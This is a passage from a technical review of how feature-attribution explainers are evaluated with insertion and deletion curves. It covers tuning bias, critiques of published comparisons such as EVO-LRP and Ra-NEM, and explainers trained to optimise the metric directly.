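The gain from each extra try shrinks quickly, so giving the rivals a small search removes much of their disadvantage. A rival with one try trails an explainer with 1,000 tries by 0.065 on average, and a rival with ten tries trails it by 0.034.

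The gap in a real search can be larger or smaller than in this model. Neighbouring settings on a fine grid produce similar maps, so 100 grid points may be equivalent to far fewer than 100 independent draws. Scores also have a ceiling, since no map can beat the best possible order of the features. But a search that concentrates on promising settings can find better ones than random draws would.

Researchers also have to decide whether to give each method equal computation or an equal number of tries. With equal computation, LRP would get about 40 tries for each new set of RISE masks, according to the estimate in the previous section. Since $m_{40}$ is 2.16, a standard deviation of 0.02 would give LRP an advantage of about 0.043. This advantage would disappear if both methods got the same number of tries.

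### Selection bias from reusing the images

So far the example has used true scores, but a researcher only sees averages over a limited number of images. A setting can have the highest average because it is good or because it happened to do well on those images, and usually both contribute.

To separate the two, let the true scores of the settings have a standard deviation of $\tau$. On any one image, let a setting's score differ from its true score by a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Assume that both distributions are normal and that the errors are independent across images and across settings. If the researcher tries $n$ settings on $N$ images, the winner's expected lead over the average setting is

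$$\text{apparent gain} = m_n\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}},$$

and the expected part of that lead that is real is

$$\text{real gain} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N}\times\text{apparent gain}.$$

The fraction in the second formula is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between the settings. Selection bias is the rest of the apparent gain. For 100 settings with $\tau = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the formulas give these results:

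| | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one setting's average | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Apparent gain | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| Real gain | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Selection bias | 0.049 | 0.007 |

With 100 images, more than half of the apparent gain is luck. The noise also leads the researcher to choose a worse setting, which is only 0.031 above the average. With perfect measurement, the researcher would choose the best of the 100 settings, which is 0.050 above the average.

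This is enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose an untuned rival method has a true score 0.04 above the family's average. It is better than the chosen setting, whose true lead over the average is 0.031, but it appears to lose by 0.04. Trying more settings on the same images increases the bias. With 1,000 settings and 100 images, the apparent gain rises to 0.104, of which only 0.040 is real.

In practice, researchers score all settings on the same images instead of drawing new ones for each setting, so the errors aren't independent as assumed, and the bias is smaller. A photograph that the model can classify from a few pixels has a high insertion area under almost every setting, so it raises all the averages together and doesn't favour any one setting. If two settings' errors on the same image have a correlation of $\rho$, only the part that they don't share affects the choice, so $\sigma^2$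 in the formulas becomes $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$.

With 100 shared images and a correlation of 0.5, the apparent gain is 0.067 and the real gain is 0.038. With a correlation of 0.9, the apparent gain is 0.054 and the real gain is 0.047, the same as for 1,000 images with independent errors. Selection bias is therefore smaller when a search compares settings that produce similar maps than when it covers settings that produce very different ones.

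The shared part of the error still affects the published average. With a correlation of 0.9 and 100 images, it has a standard deviation of 0.024. It largely cancels if the researcher scores the rival methods on the same images, but not if the researcher copies their scores from a paper that used other images.

When a search varies only the random seed, nearly all of the gain is luck. If LIME's insertion area has the spread that Bansal and colleagues found, and varies independently across images, the best of five seeds on 100 images would appear about 0.005 better than the average seed, but this lead would disappear on new images.

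### Settings that fit the metric

A search can also find settings that match choices made in the metric. In the two-feature model from earlier, Integrated Gradients gave the best deletion order when its starting input matched the metric's replacement values. A search over starting inputs would therefore pick $(0, 0)$ if the metric replaces removed features with zeros, and $(0, 4)$ if it uses their averages.

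Tuning doesn't help SmoothGrad here, because every noise level gives the same feature order on a linear model. SmoothGrad ties with Integrated Gradients when the metric replaces features with averages, but loses when it replaces them with zeros, with a deletion area of 4.5 against 3.5. After tuning, Integrated Gradients wins or ties under both rules because it has a setting that matches the metric's replacement rule.

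Testing on new images wouldn't reveal this bias. The metric would apply the same rule for missing pixels to every image, so the tuned explainer would keep its advantage. Matching the metric's rule can still be appropriate, as discussed earlier, but the resulting advantage wouldn't show that Integrated Gradients is more faithful under every definition of "missing".

The same problem can arise with step size. Suppose the metric edits whole squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Differences in score between pixels within a square then don't affect the curve, so the search can select settings that give every pixel in a square the same score. Those settings might do worse on a metric that edits single pixels, because all 256 pixels in each square would be tied.

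*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes an extreme case from work on language models. The explainer Value Zeroing measures how the model's prediction changes when features are set to zero. According to the paper, it should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that track the predicted probability. The paper instead records how often the predicted class changes as it removes words in steps of 5%, and suggests that this measure may reduce Value Zeroing's advantage.

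"Upper bound" is too strong if the explainer zeroes one feature at a time. Suppose the model's score is high whenever either of two words is present. Zeroing one word changes nothing, so both words get an attribution of zero, even though removing both would sharply lower the model's score. But the explainer has a built-in advantage, and recording class changes probably doesn't remove all of it, because the explainer still measures the effect of zeroing.

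The effect can be large enough to matter on real networks. In Blücher and colleagues' experiment with Shapley values, choosing the fill that matched the metric raised the score by up to 0.07, more than the gap between many competing explainers. Møller and colleagues kept their test images separate from their training images, but they also trained with the zero and blur fills used in their test.

Scoring the tuned settings on a different metric can expose this kind of fit. If they beat the defaults on a metric with another fill, the gain isn't specific to the first fill. If they do worse than the defaults, the search may have exploited a quirk of the first metric, or the two metrics may reward different properties. In the experiments described earlier, for example, finer patches improved deletion scores and worsened insertion scores, and neither result was an error.

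### EVO-LRP

In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) tuned one explainer, LRP, on the same metrics they then used to compare it with others. They used LRP to explain VGG16's predictions on ImageNet photographs. Every layer used the same propagation rule, but the rule's constant could differ between layers, so there were 16 constants to choose.

Zhang and colleagues chose the constants with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly generates candidates near the best ones found so far. Each generation had 100 candidates, and the search ran for up to 300 generations, so it could test up to 30,000 configurations. It scored them on a random batch of 64 images. The competing methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP-0, the basic propagation rule without a stabilising term. They report no tuning for any of these methods.

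The study used three metrics. Faithfulness correlation measures how well the attribution scores of masked features track the model's output. Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is, and average sensitivity measures how much it changes when the input changes slightly. None of these is an insertion or deletion curve, so the study shows how tuning can affect a comparison but doesn't measure its effect on those curves. The next table gives the published averages, with standard deviations across images for faithfulness correlation.

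| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 ± 2.07 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 ± 0.018 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 ± 0.074 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 ± 0.012 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Tuned LRP, alpha-beta rule | 1.46 ± 0.11 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| Tuned LRP, epsilon rule | 0.058 ± 0.008 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

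The faithfulness values can't be right as described. Zhang and colleagues define the metric as

$$\big|\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{logits}(x_{\setminus S}),\, R_S\big)\big|,$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ masked and $R_S$ is the relevance of those features. The absolute value of a correlation can't exceed 1, and neither can an average of such values, yet the table has 1.46 and 2.24. The experiment must have computed something else. If that quantity depends on the size of the attribution scores, part of the difference between explainers may reflect only their scales.

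The published sparseness values don't fit their formula either. The formula divides the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is never below 1, but all the published values are below 1. The ratio is also larger for less sparse maps, when a sparseness measure should be smaller for them.

Even taken at face value, the results don't support the claim that the tuned alpha-beta rule beat its rivals on every metric, because LIME has a higher average faithfulness score. Zhang and colleagues discount this result because LIME's scores vary a lot between images, but that doesn't make the average wrong. Even if they had tested LIME on only 64 images, the standard error of its average would be about 0.26, a third of its 0.78 lead.

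A search could also exploit the absolute value in the stated formula. It discards the direction of the correlation, so a map with all its signs reversed gets the same faithfulness score as the original.

The clearest problem in this comparison is the unequal search budget, with up to 30,000 configurations for the tuned method and one for each rival. The comparison also leaves out the alpha-beta rule at its usual constants. The only untuned version of LRP uses a different rule, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the search and how much came from changing the rule.

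The epsilon rule's result gives some reason to doubt the search. The allowed values of $\epsilon$ went down almost to zero, where the rule is practically identical to LRP-0. A good search for faithfulness should therefore have found settings that scored at least as well as LRP-0, apart from sampling noise, but the tuned rule scored 0.058 and LRP-0 scored 0.086. The search may have stopped at a poor solution, or settings that did well on the 64 images may have done worse on others.

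It is unclear how much selection bias the results contain, because Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they excluded the 64 tuning images from the reported averages or how many images those averages cover. Those 64 images would hardly affect an average over all 50,000 validation images, but the bias could be large if the reported scores come from the tuning batch alone.

Each of the three scores for a rule also appears to come from settings tuned for that metric, while each rival used the same settings for all three. This probably mattered little for the alpha-beta rule, because its scores barely changed when Zhang and colleagues tuned it for two metrics at once (1.44 for faithfulness and 0.672 for sparseness). They didn't test whether the gains carry over to a metric not used in the search, such as a deletion curve.

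### Evidence from other comparisons in machine learning

Researchers have measured these effects more directly in comparisons of trained models. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied classifiers whose hyperparameters they chose by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. They first used artificial data, for which they could also compute the true error. The cross-validation error kept falling during the search, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps because the search had started to fit chance patterns in the sample.

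Having more hyperparameters made this worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that had a separate scale for each input feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one by making all the scales equal, so its best settings had to be at least as good. It got a better selection score on 11 of 13 data sets but a higher test error on 10. On heart-disease data, the selection score improved, falling from 42.6 to 37.0, while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. An LRP search with a separate constant for every layer runs a similar risk if it uses few images.

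Cawley and Talbot also produced a false winner on purpose. They compared three classifiers under a strict procedure that chose hyperparameters separately for every split of the data. The average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, with no significant difference. They then switched one classifier to a laxer but common procedure, which chose hyperparameters on the first five splits and used the median values for all the others. That classifier's average rank improved to 1.23, a statistically significant win that they call "entirely spurious".

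The comparison was still unfair when all three classifiers used the lax procedure, because the procedure helped one classifier significantly more than another on five of the 13 data sets. Cawley and Talbot also found that it helped most when the method for choosing hyperparameters was least reliable. A comparison of explainers that tunes and tests every method on the same images may therefore still favour the explainers with the noisiest scores.

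In another test, they chose the hyperparameters once on all the data before splitting it. Although the classifier had only two hyperparameters, this made it look better than the strict procedure did on all 13 data sets. On breast-cancer data, its error appeared 1.19 percentage points lower, whereas the three classifiers had differed by only 0.22 points under the strict procedure.

Unequal tuning can also make an older method look worse than it is. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a long-established network for processing text, with two newer designs, and tuned all three with the same automatic search. The table gives test perplexity on a standard set of news text for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

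| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After the same automatic tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell (designed by an automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the recurrent highway network's developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, and call such tuning nearly unavoidable when someone develops a new model.

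They also checked how much of their own result was due to luck by retraining the best models with new random seeds. The winning runs had scored only about one standard deviation, or roughly 0.4 points of perplexity, better than the average rerun. Selection on random seeds was therefore a small problem in this study compared with unequal tuning.

The NAS cell may have been fitted to the benchmark. Its developers had used a search to optimise it on the same news text, where it came close to the LSTM. On a second collection of text, it trailed the LSTM, 69.8 to 65.9, despite new tuning. Melis and colleagues suspect that the design had overfitted the first collection but say they would need more results to be sure.

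In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found a similar pattern among generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by competing with a second network that tries to spot fakes. They compared seven variants, using the same architecture and a random search over hyperparameters for each. Most reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and the best variant could change with the number of settings tried. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat an early version of the GAN.

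The closest evidence for explainers comes from data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) observe that benchmarks mostly use the settings from the paper that introduced each method. They varied those settings and scored the methods by how well they predicted the outputs of 50 retrained models. For one method, raising a single constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score. The best settings also differed between data sets and models.

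Wang and colleagues also explain why TRAK, a method that compresses the model's gradients, had earlier scored worse when it kept more of the gradients' detail. They found that the more detailed version needed a larger value of the same constant, and that after tuning it did better than the compressed one. Comparing the two at one fixed value would have supported the wrong conclusion.

Tuning an explainer takes a lot of compute when the metric requires retraining the model. Insertion and deletion curves only require running an existing model, so researchers can more easily tune explainers properly, and can also more easily search for a high score on the metric they report.

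No equivalent study of feature attribution seems to exist. Pahde and colleagues, and Pihlgren and Främling, showed that an explainer's settings can change its score considerably, but no one seems to have directly measured how the ranking of explainers changes with the tuning budget, or how far a winning setting's score drops on new images. The standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.25 in the worked example are therefore assumptions, and the amount of selection bias in published insertion and deletion comparisons is unknown. The experiment with matching fills measures one form of metric fitting, but there also appears to be no test that tunes several explainers equally on one removal metric and compares them on another.

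### Comparing defaults, tuned bests or whole distributions

Researchers disagree about which score should represent an explainer that has many possible settings. The choice can change the winner even with equal budgets and perfect measurement. Suppose the true scores of explainer P's settings have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while those of explainer Q have a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the defaults are average settings, the expected best scores are:

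| Settings tried for each explainer | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.525 | 0.555 |

P is better for someone who runs the software with its default settings, but Q is better for anyone who can try four or more settings, because its scores vary more and its best settings score further above its mean.

Comparing explainers at their default settings is useful because many people will use those settings. The comparison also takes little compute, other researchers can repeat it exactly, and the evaluator can't favour one method during a search. But defaults aren't neutral, as the previous section explained, and they may themselves come from a search on the same ImageNet photographs that the benchmark uses. They are an especially poor basis for claiming that a new explainer beats older ones, because the new explainer's developers have usually adjusted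 it to the task at hand.

Comparing methods at their best tuned settings corrects for some having been tuned less than others, as the LSTM results show, but the result still depends on how the researcher searches. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that searching one range of hyperparameters can lead researchers to conclude that one algorithm is better, while searching another range can lead them to conclude the opposite. A researcher can therefore give every explainer 100 tries and still favour one of them by choosing a better range for it.

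Equal numbers of tries also favour explainers with few settings, because a small search covers more of their options. Lucic and colleagues accept this as fair because people who use the methods face the same difficulty. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that a fair assessment of training algorithms has to include the effort of finding good settings. This view is reasonable for practical advice, but it is less relevant to which explainer can produce the most faithful map, because a method that is hard to tune may still be the most faithful at its best settings.

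Lucic and colleagues recommend summarizing the whole distribution of results instead of reporting the best one. The distribution shows how an explainer performs in typical use and how much a search can improve its score. But it depends on which settings the researcher includes. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, for example, occlusion had a lower average insertion area when the range included small patches. Adding settings that nobody would choose can make an explainer look worse on average without affecting its best map.

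The distribution is most useful when reported as the expected best score at each tuning budget, as in the table for P and Q, provided that the researcher justifies the search ranges and measures the scores on images that the search didn't use. A reader with no time to tune can look at the first row, and one planning a search can look at the row that matches their budget. If one explainer leads in every row, it no longer matters whether the comparison uses defaults or tuned bests. If the lead changes, as it does here, the researcher has to state the budget when claiming that either explainer is better.

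## Building explainers that optimise the curve directly

Tuning an explainer's settings on insertion and deletion curves can only find maps that those settings can produce. Some researchers remove that limit and search directly for the map with the best curve, so the metric becomes the explainer's objective.

### Searching for the best order

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the model, the input and the attribution map. An explainer can therefore compute its own score and search for a map that improves it, whereas a classifier can't compute its own accuracy because it doesn't have the correct labels. Zhou and Shah call such metrics *solvable*, and ask why anyone who accepts one as the measure of quality would use an explainer that doesn't optimise it directly.

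Some older explainers are already optimal for a metric. For example, one metric is the correlation between an explainer's ranking of the words and the drop in score when each word is removed by itself. Occlusion's attributions are exactly those drops, so its correlation is always 1.

For a text of $L$ words, Zhou and Shah average comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every number of words and subtract the second from the first. The intact score cancels, which leaves

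$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}(I_k - D_k).$$

This is insertion minus deletion with plain averages. The average sentence in their tests has 19 words and about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible orders, so they use *beam search*:

1. Try every word in first place and compute the first terms of the sum.
2. Keep the $B$ best beginnings.
3. Extend each one with every remaining word and add the next term.
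4. Keep the $B$ best again, and continue until every word has a rank.

A larger $B$ protects against choices that look good only at first. Suppose the score is $0.1 + 0.2p + 0.7\,(q \text{ and } r)$ and the search optimises insertion alone. With $B = 1$, the search puts $p$ first, because neither $q$ nor $r$ raises the score by itself, and ends with an area of 0.383. With $B = 2$, it also keeps an order that starts with $q$ or $r$, and reaches 0.483.

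Zhou and Shah explained a RoBERTa classifier's predictions on sentences from film reviews, with $B = 100$:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
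| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. With $B = 1$ it took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.697. The search doesn't scale to pixels, though, because even with $B = 1$, ranking $L$ features takes about $L(L+1)$ model runs. That is 380 runs for 19 words but about 2.5 billion for a 224 × 224 image, so Zhou and Shah's software ranks superpixels when it explains images.

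Hase and colleagues had already searched for explanations that optimise the same two measures. They looked for a separate set of words at each of four sizes, so the best small set didn't have to be part of the best large one. When every method had the same compute budget, only the one that runs several local searches in parallel consistently beat random search.

Zhou and Shah used four other metrics to check whether the search was exploiting quirks of its target metric, with mixed results. The search needed to remove 25.2% of the words to change the predicted class, compared with 28.1% for LIME, but it scored lower than LIME on the correlation with single-word drops (0.438 against 0.527). They also added random noise to the rankings. The searched orders still scored best on their target metric after many words had swapped places, so the high scores don't depend on one exact sequence of deletions.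 But all of these checks delete words from the same classifier's input, so any quirk in how it handles incomplete sentences would affect them all.

### Training a network to rank pixels

For images, Møller and colleagues train a network to predict a good order instead of searching for one each time. Their explainer, Ra-NEM, learns from 10,000 unlabelled images in the following way:

1. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, processes an image. A *masking network* reads the classifier's internal features and gives each pixel $i$ a score $a_i$.
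2. The algorithm draws a random subset size $k$.
3. It adds a random number $g_i$ to each score and keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest totals.
4. It replaces all the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, choosing one of the three at random.
5. The classifier processes the masked image. The loss is minus the probability of the class $c$ that it predicted for the intact image:

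$$\ell = -\big[\Phi\big(\omega(x, \mathrm{top}_k(a+g))\big)\big]_c,$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier and $\omega$ fills in the pixels outside the top $k$.

6. The gradient of this loss updates the masking network.

Since $k$ varies during training, the network has to learn an order that works at every size. This uses the same idea as estimating the area under the curve from sampled points.

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which turns the top-$k$ selection into a random draw without replacement. The chance that pixel $i$ comes first is $e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. With only two pixels, scored 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one would come first 88% of the time. Training therefore sometimes includes pixels whose scores are just below the cut-off.

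Even with the noise, the selection can't be trained directly, because each pixel is either in or out and a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The algorithm therefore gives the classifier a hard mask but computes gradients as if the mask were a smooth function of how far each pixel's total is from the cut-off.

Every training mask keeps the top pixels, whichever fill it uses, in line with Møller and colleagues' unusual definition of deletion. Ra-NEM's training therefore never includes an image with those pixels removed.

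### How far Ra-NEM's lead holds

The table shows insertion minus deletion on 1,000 ImageNet images. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise to an image to find the regions whose information the classifier needs. NEMt is an earlier masking network that separates important pixels from unimportant ones without ranking them. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

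| Explainer | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not tested | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM ranks first on three models and fifth on VGG16. IBA's average covers only the three convolutional networks. On those three, Ra-NEM averages 0.490, and RISE nearly matches IBA, with 0.451 against 0.455.

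Some of Ra-NEM's leads are less secure than the averages suggest. The appendix's list of highly significant differences omits RISE on ResNet50 and Integrated Gradients on ViT, the runners-up on two of the three models where Ra-NEM comes first. On the third, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM's lead over NEMt is 0.095 in the text but 0.028 according to the appendix values.

Møller and colleagues also trained Ra-NEM five more times for ResNet50. The scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, with an average of 0.591, so the published 0.607 is higher than all five. The published run would be the best of the six by chance one time in six, but its lead over RISE is 0.039, while the reruns lead by 0.023 on average.

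Another comparison, labelled as ResNet50, contains an error. It sets Ra-NEM's ResNet50 score against rivals' scores that match the averages over all four models:

| Explainer | Score in the comparison | ResNet50 score in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.294 | 0.396 |
| GradSHAP | 0.343 | 0.389 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.397 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The comparison is meant to show that filtering high-frequency noise out of the gradients helps the three competing methods, but not enough to match Ra-NEM. Gradient saliency scores 0.308 with filtering, which looks like an improvement on 0.294 but is worse than 0.396. If the filtered scores really are for ResNet50, filtering helps only Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM scores best either way, but its lead is smaller than the comparison suggests.

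Møller and colleagues argue that Ra-NEM's results don't depend on the replacement rule. On ConvNeXt, they repeated the test with noise, zeros and blur, and Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients each time. Its lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros but only 0.063 with blur. Since Ra-NEM was trained with all three rules, this test doesn't show how it would do with a new one. RISE beat Integrated Gradients under each single rule, but lost to it in the main test, which uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

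A smaller experiment in the appendix gives better evidence. A version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 in the main test on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.468 for the full version, even though the test used blur and zeros as fills. Ra-NEM therefore probably did not just memorise the effects of those two fills, at least on this network, though none of the three fills resembles a natural image.

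Ra-NEM also does well on most other measures. The minimal deletion set is the share of pixels that the evaluator must replace with zeros before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this share was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. On ConvNeXt, it was 21.2% for Ra-NEM and 43.8% for RISE. A lower share is better, so the test must be removing the highest-ranked pixels first, an order that Ra-NEM wasn't trained on. This result is the strongest evidence that Ra-NEM learned more than its training task, although its training also replaced pixels with zeros.

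Ra-NEM's maps were also the most stable, with an average sensitivity of 0.152. On the three convolutional networks, however, its sensitivity was only slightly lower than IBA's (0.184 compared with 0.189).

The last check randomises the classifier's weights and measures how similar the maps remain. Ra-NEM's average correlation was 0.051, close to the ideal of zero, and Møller and colleagues conclude that the masking network hasn't simply learned to outline objects. But the check can't rule this out, because the masking network receives the image only through the classifier's internal features, which randomisation scrambles. Even a masking network that had learned only to outline objects would then produce a very different map.

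### *Learn to Rank*

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer called AHA on both curves, including deletion of the most important regions first. They warn that optimising single pixels could teach an explainer to exploit fine artefacts that the classifier happens to react to. AHA therefore trains on regions, although its final maps score individual pixels:

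1. The explainer produces a map for an image and a class. The algorithm lays a grid of random size and position over the map and averages the scores in each cell.
2. It compares each cell's score with evenly spaced target values, one per rank, and adds Gumbel noise.
3. It rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn until each sums to one. The entries then express how strongly each cell occupies each rank.
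4. Adding up the first $k$ ranks gives a soft mask, in which a cell can be partly present.
5. The classifier processes the masked images at 16 points on each curve. The loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area, plus a penalty for isolated peaks in the map.

The soft masks make the loss differentiable, but they also make it depend on the size of the scores. With two cells, no noise and the published temperature of 1, the top-1 mask gives the higher-scored cell a weight of $1/(1+e^{-0.5\,\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the gap between the scores. The weight is 0.62 for a gap of 1 and 0.99 for a gap of 10. The explainer can therefore sharpen its masks by spreading its scores further apart, even though the real metric uses only their order.

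AHA had an insertion area minus deletion area of 0.473 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a vision transformer and averaging over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. TIS, which drops subsets of patches and measures the effect, scored 0.496 but took 1.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.016 for AHA. AHA scored higher than TIS, at 0.527, only after three further training steps on each test image. Those steps minimise the same loss on the image being scored, so they should improve the score.

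Schinagl and colleagues state three limits. Every new classifier needs its own training run, which took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Training also needs representative data. Finally, insertion and deletion are proxies for the quality of an explanation and have known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the fill.

Another limitation is that AHA processes the image with DINOv3, a separate general-purpose image network, and without refinement uses the classifier only to choose which class to explain. Sharp outlines in its maps may therefore reflect what DINOv3 has learned about objects. When Schinagl and colleagues applied an explainer trained for one transformer to another, it lost only 6% to 9% of its score. They present this as useful transfer, and the two transformers may well rely on the same evidence, but it also means that most of the score doesn't require information about the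 particular classifier.

### Definition or proxy

Suppose someone wants to know which pixels, shown on a blurred background, are enough for the classifier to recognise a hammer. The insertion curve measures this directly, so an optimised order with a larger area than LIME's is a better answer, regardless of how the explainer found it. Møller and colleagues add that many explainers already look for a small set of features that preserves the prediction, and that optimising the area extends this goal to sets of every size. Even someone who doubts the metric can use an optimised order to estimate the best attainable area on an input.

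The case against optimisation starts from a different question: what did the classifier rely on in the intact photograph? One of Ra-NEM's maps highlights the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. The outline may be enough on a black background, where it works like a drawing, but that doesn't show that the classifier relied on it when the whole hammer was visible.

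For this second question, the curve is only a proxy, so it is subject to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A high insertion area is evidence in favour of LIME because LIME's design doesn't guarantee it. We would expect an explainer trained on the area to score well whether or not its maps are faithful, so its high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

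Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that scores can change greatly while the explanations stay the same. They wrapped a text classifier in a second model that detects whether an input is a complete review, a rationale alone or a review without its rationale. The wrapper passes complete reviews to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations don't change. For a rationale alone, the wrapper reports full confidence in the predicted class, and for a review without its rationale, it reports none. On film reviews, this raised one explainer's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89.

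Random rationales rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's unwrapped score of 0.38. (The paper prints identical results for random rationales on a second data set, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.)

Ra-NEM, AHA and beam search can't use this trick, because they don't change the classifier. The inflated scores are also correct in a narrow sense, since the wrapped model's confidence does fall when the rationale is removed. But they depend entirely on how the model treats incomplete inputs, which may have nothing to do with how it treats complete ones. An optimised explainer also relies on the model's behaviour on incomplete inputs when it searches for the feature order that scores best.

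Zhou and Shah take the objection seriously but conclude that beam search passes their tests. They also observe that anyone can turn an explainer into a metric by measuring how far other maps are from its own, and that the explainer then always gets the best score. A good score therefore matters only if there are independent reasons to trust the metric. They recommend testing whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation.

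### Evidence that would separate the two positions

If an optimised explainer has learned what the classifier uses, it should keep its lead when the test changes. Schinagl and colleagues partly check this by scoring the same explainers under two protocols. One of the explainers, MDA, searches for the best order of patches for each image. MDA's developers designed the second protocol, which uses a black fill for deletion and, for insertion, a blur chosen for each image.

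| Protocol | TIS | MDA | AHA without refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images, average over three fills | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| 5,000 high-confidence images, MDA's fills | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.716 |

TIS, the only one of the three that doesn't optimise the curves, moves from first place to last. The images and the fills both changed, so we can't tell from the table which caused the reversal. ROAD uses a smooth fill that differs from all of these. On the 5,000 images, AHA scored 0.555 on ROAD, TIS 0.543 and MDA 0.498, so AHA still has a small lead but MDA no longer beats TIS.

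A stricter test would use kinds of fill that the explainer wasn't trained on. For Ra-NEM, these could be patches from other photographs or a diffusion model's fills, or the evaluator could remove patches from the transformer's input instead of filling them. If Ra-NEM kept its lead, it would be hard to attribute that lead to the training fills. If the lead shrank sharply, the result would be harder to interpret, because a new fill also changes what "missing" means.

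Planted features avoid that difficulty because they don't rely on removal. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted the label, and added or replaced words to match the new labels. A classifier trained on these texts can succeed only by using the planted words. The table shows the share of planted words that each explainer ranked at the top.

| Planted text | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient saliency |
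|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, in both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| One word, in one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A sentence, in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| A sentence, in one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Replaced words, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Replaced words, in one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Beam search and LIME have the same average score for finding the planted words, 0.79, although beam search was clearly ahead, by 0.07, on the metric it optimises. Optimising that metric therefore didn't improve the maps overall, but it didn't make them worse either, contrary to what a strong form of Goodhart's law would predict.

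The test can penalise a faithful map, because a classifier can recognise a planted sentence from one or two of its words, and the map would then rank the other words low. Planting single words avoids this problem, but those words were so easy to find that several explainers scored perfectly.

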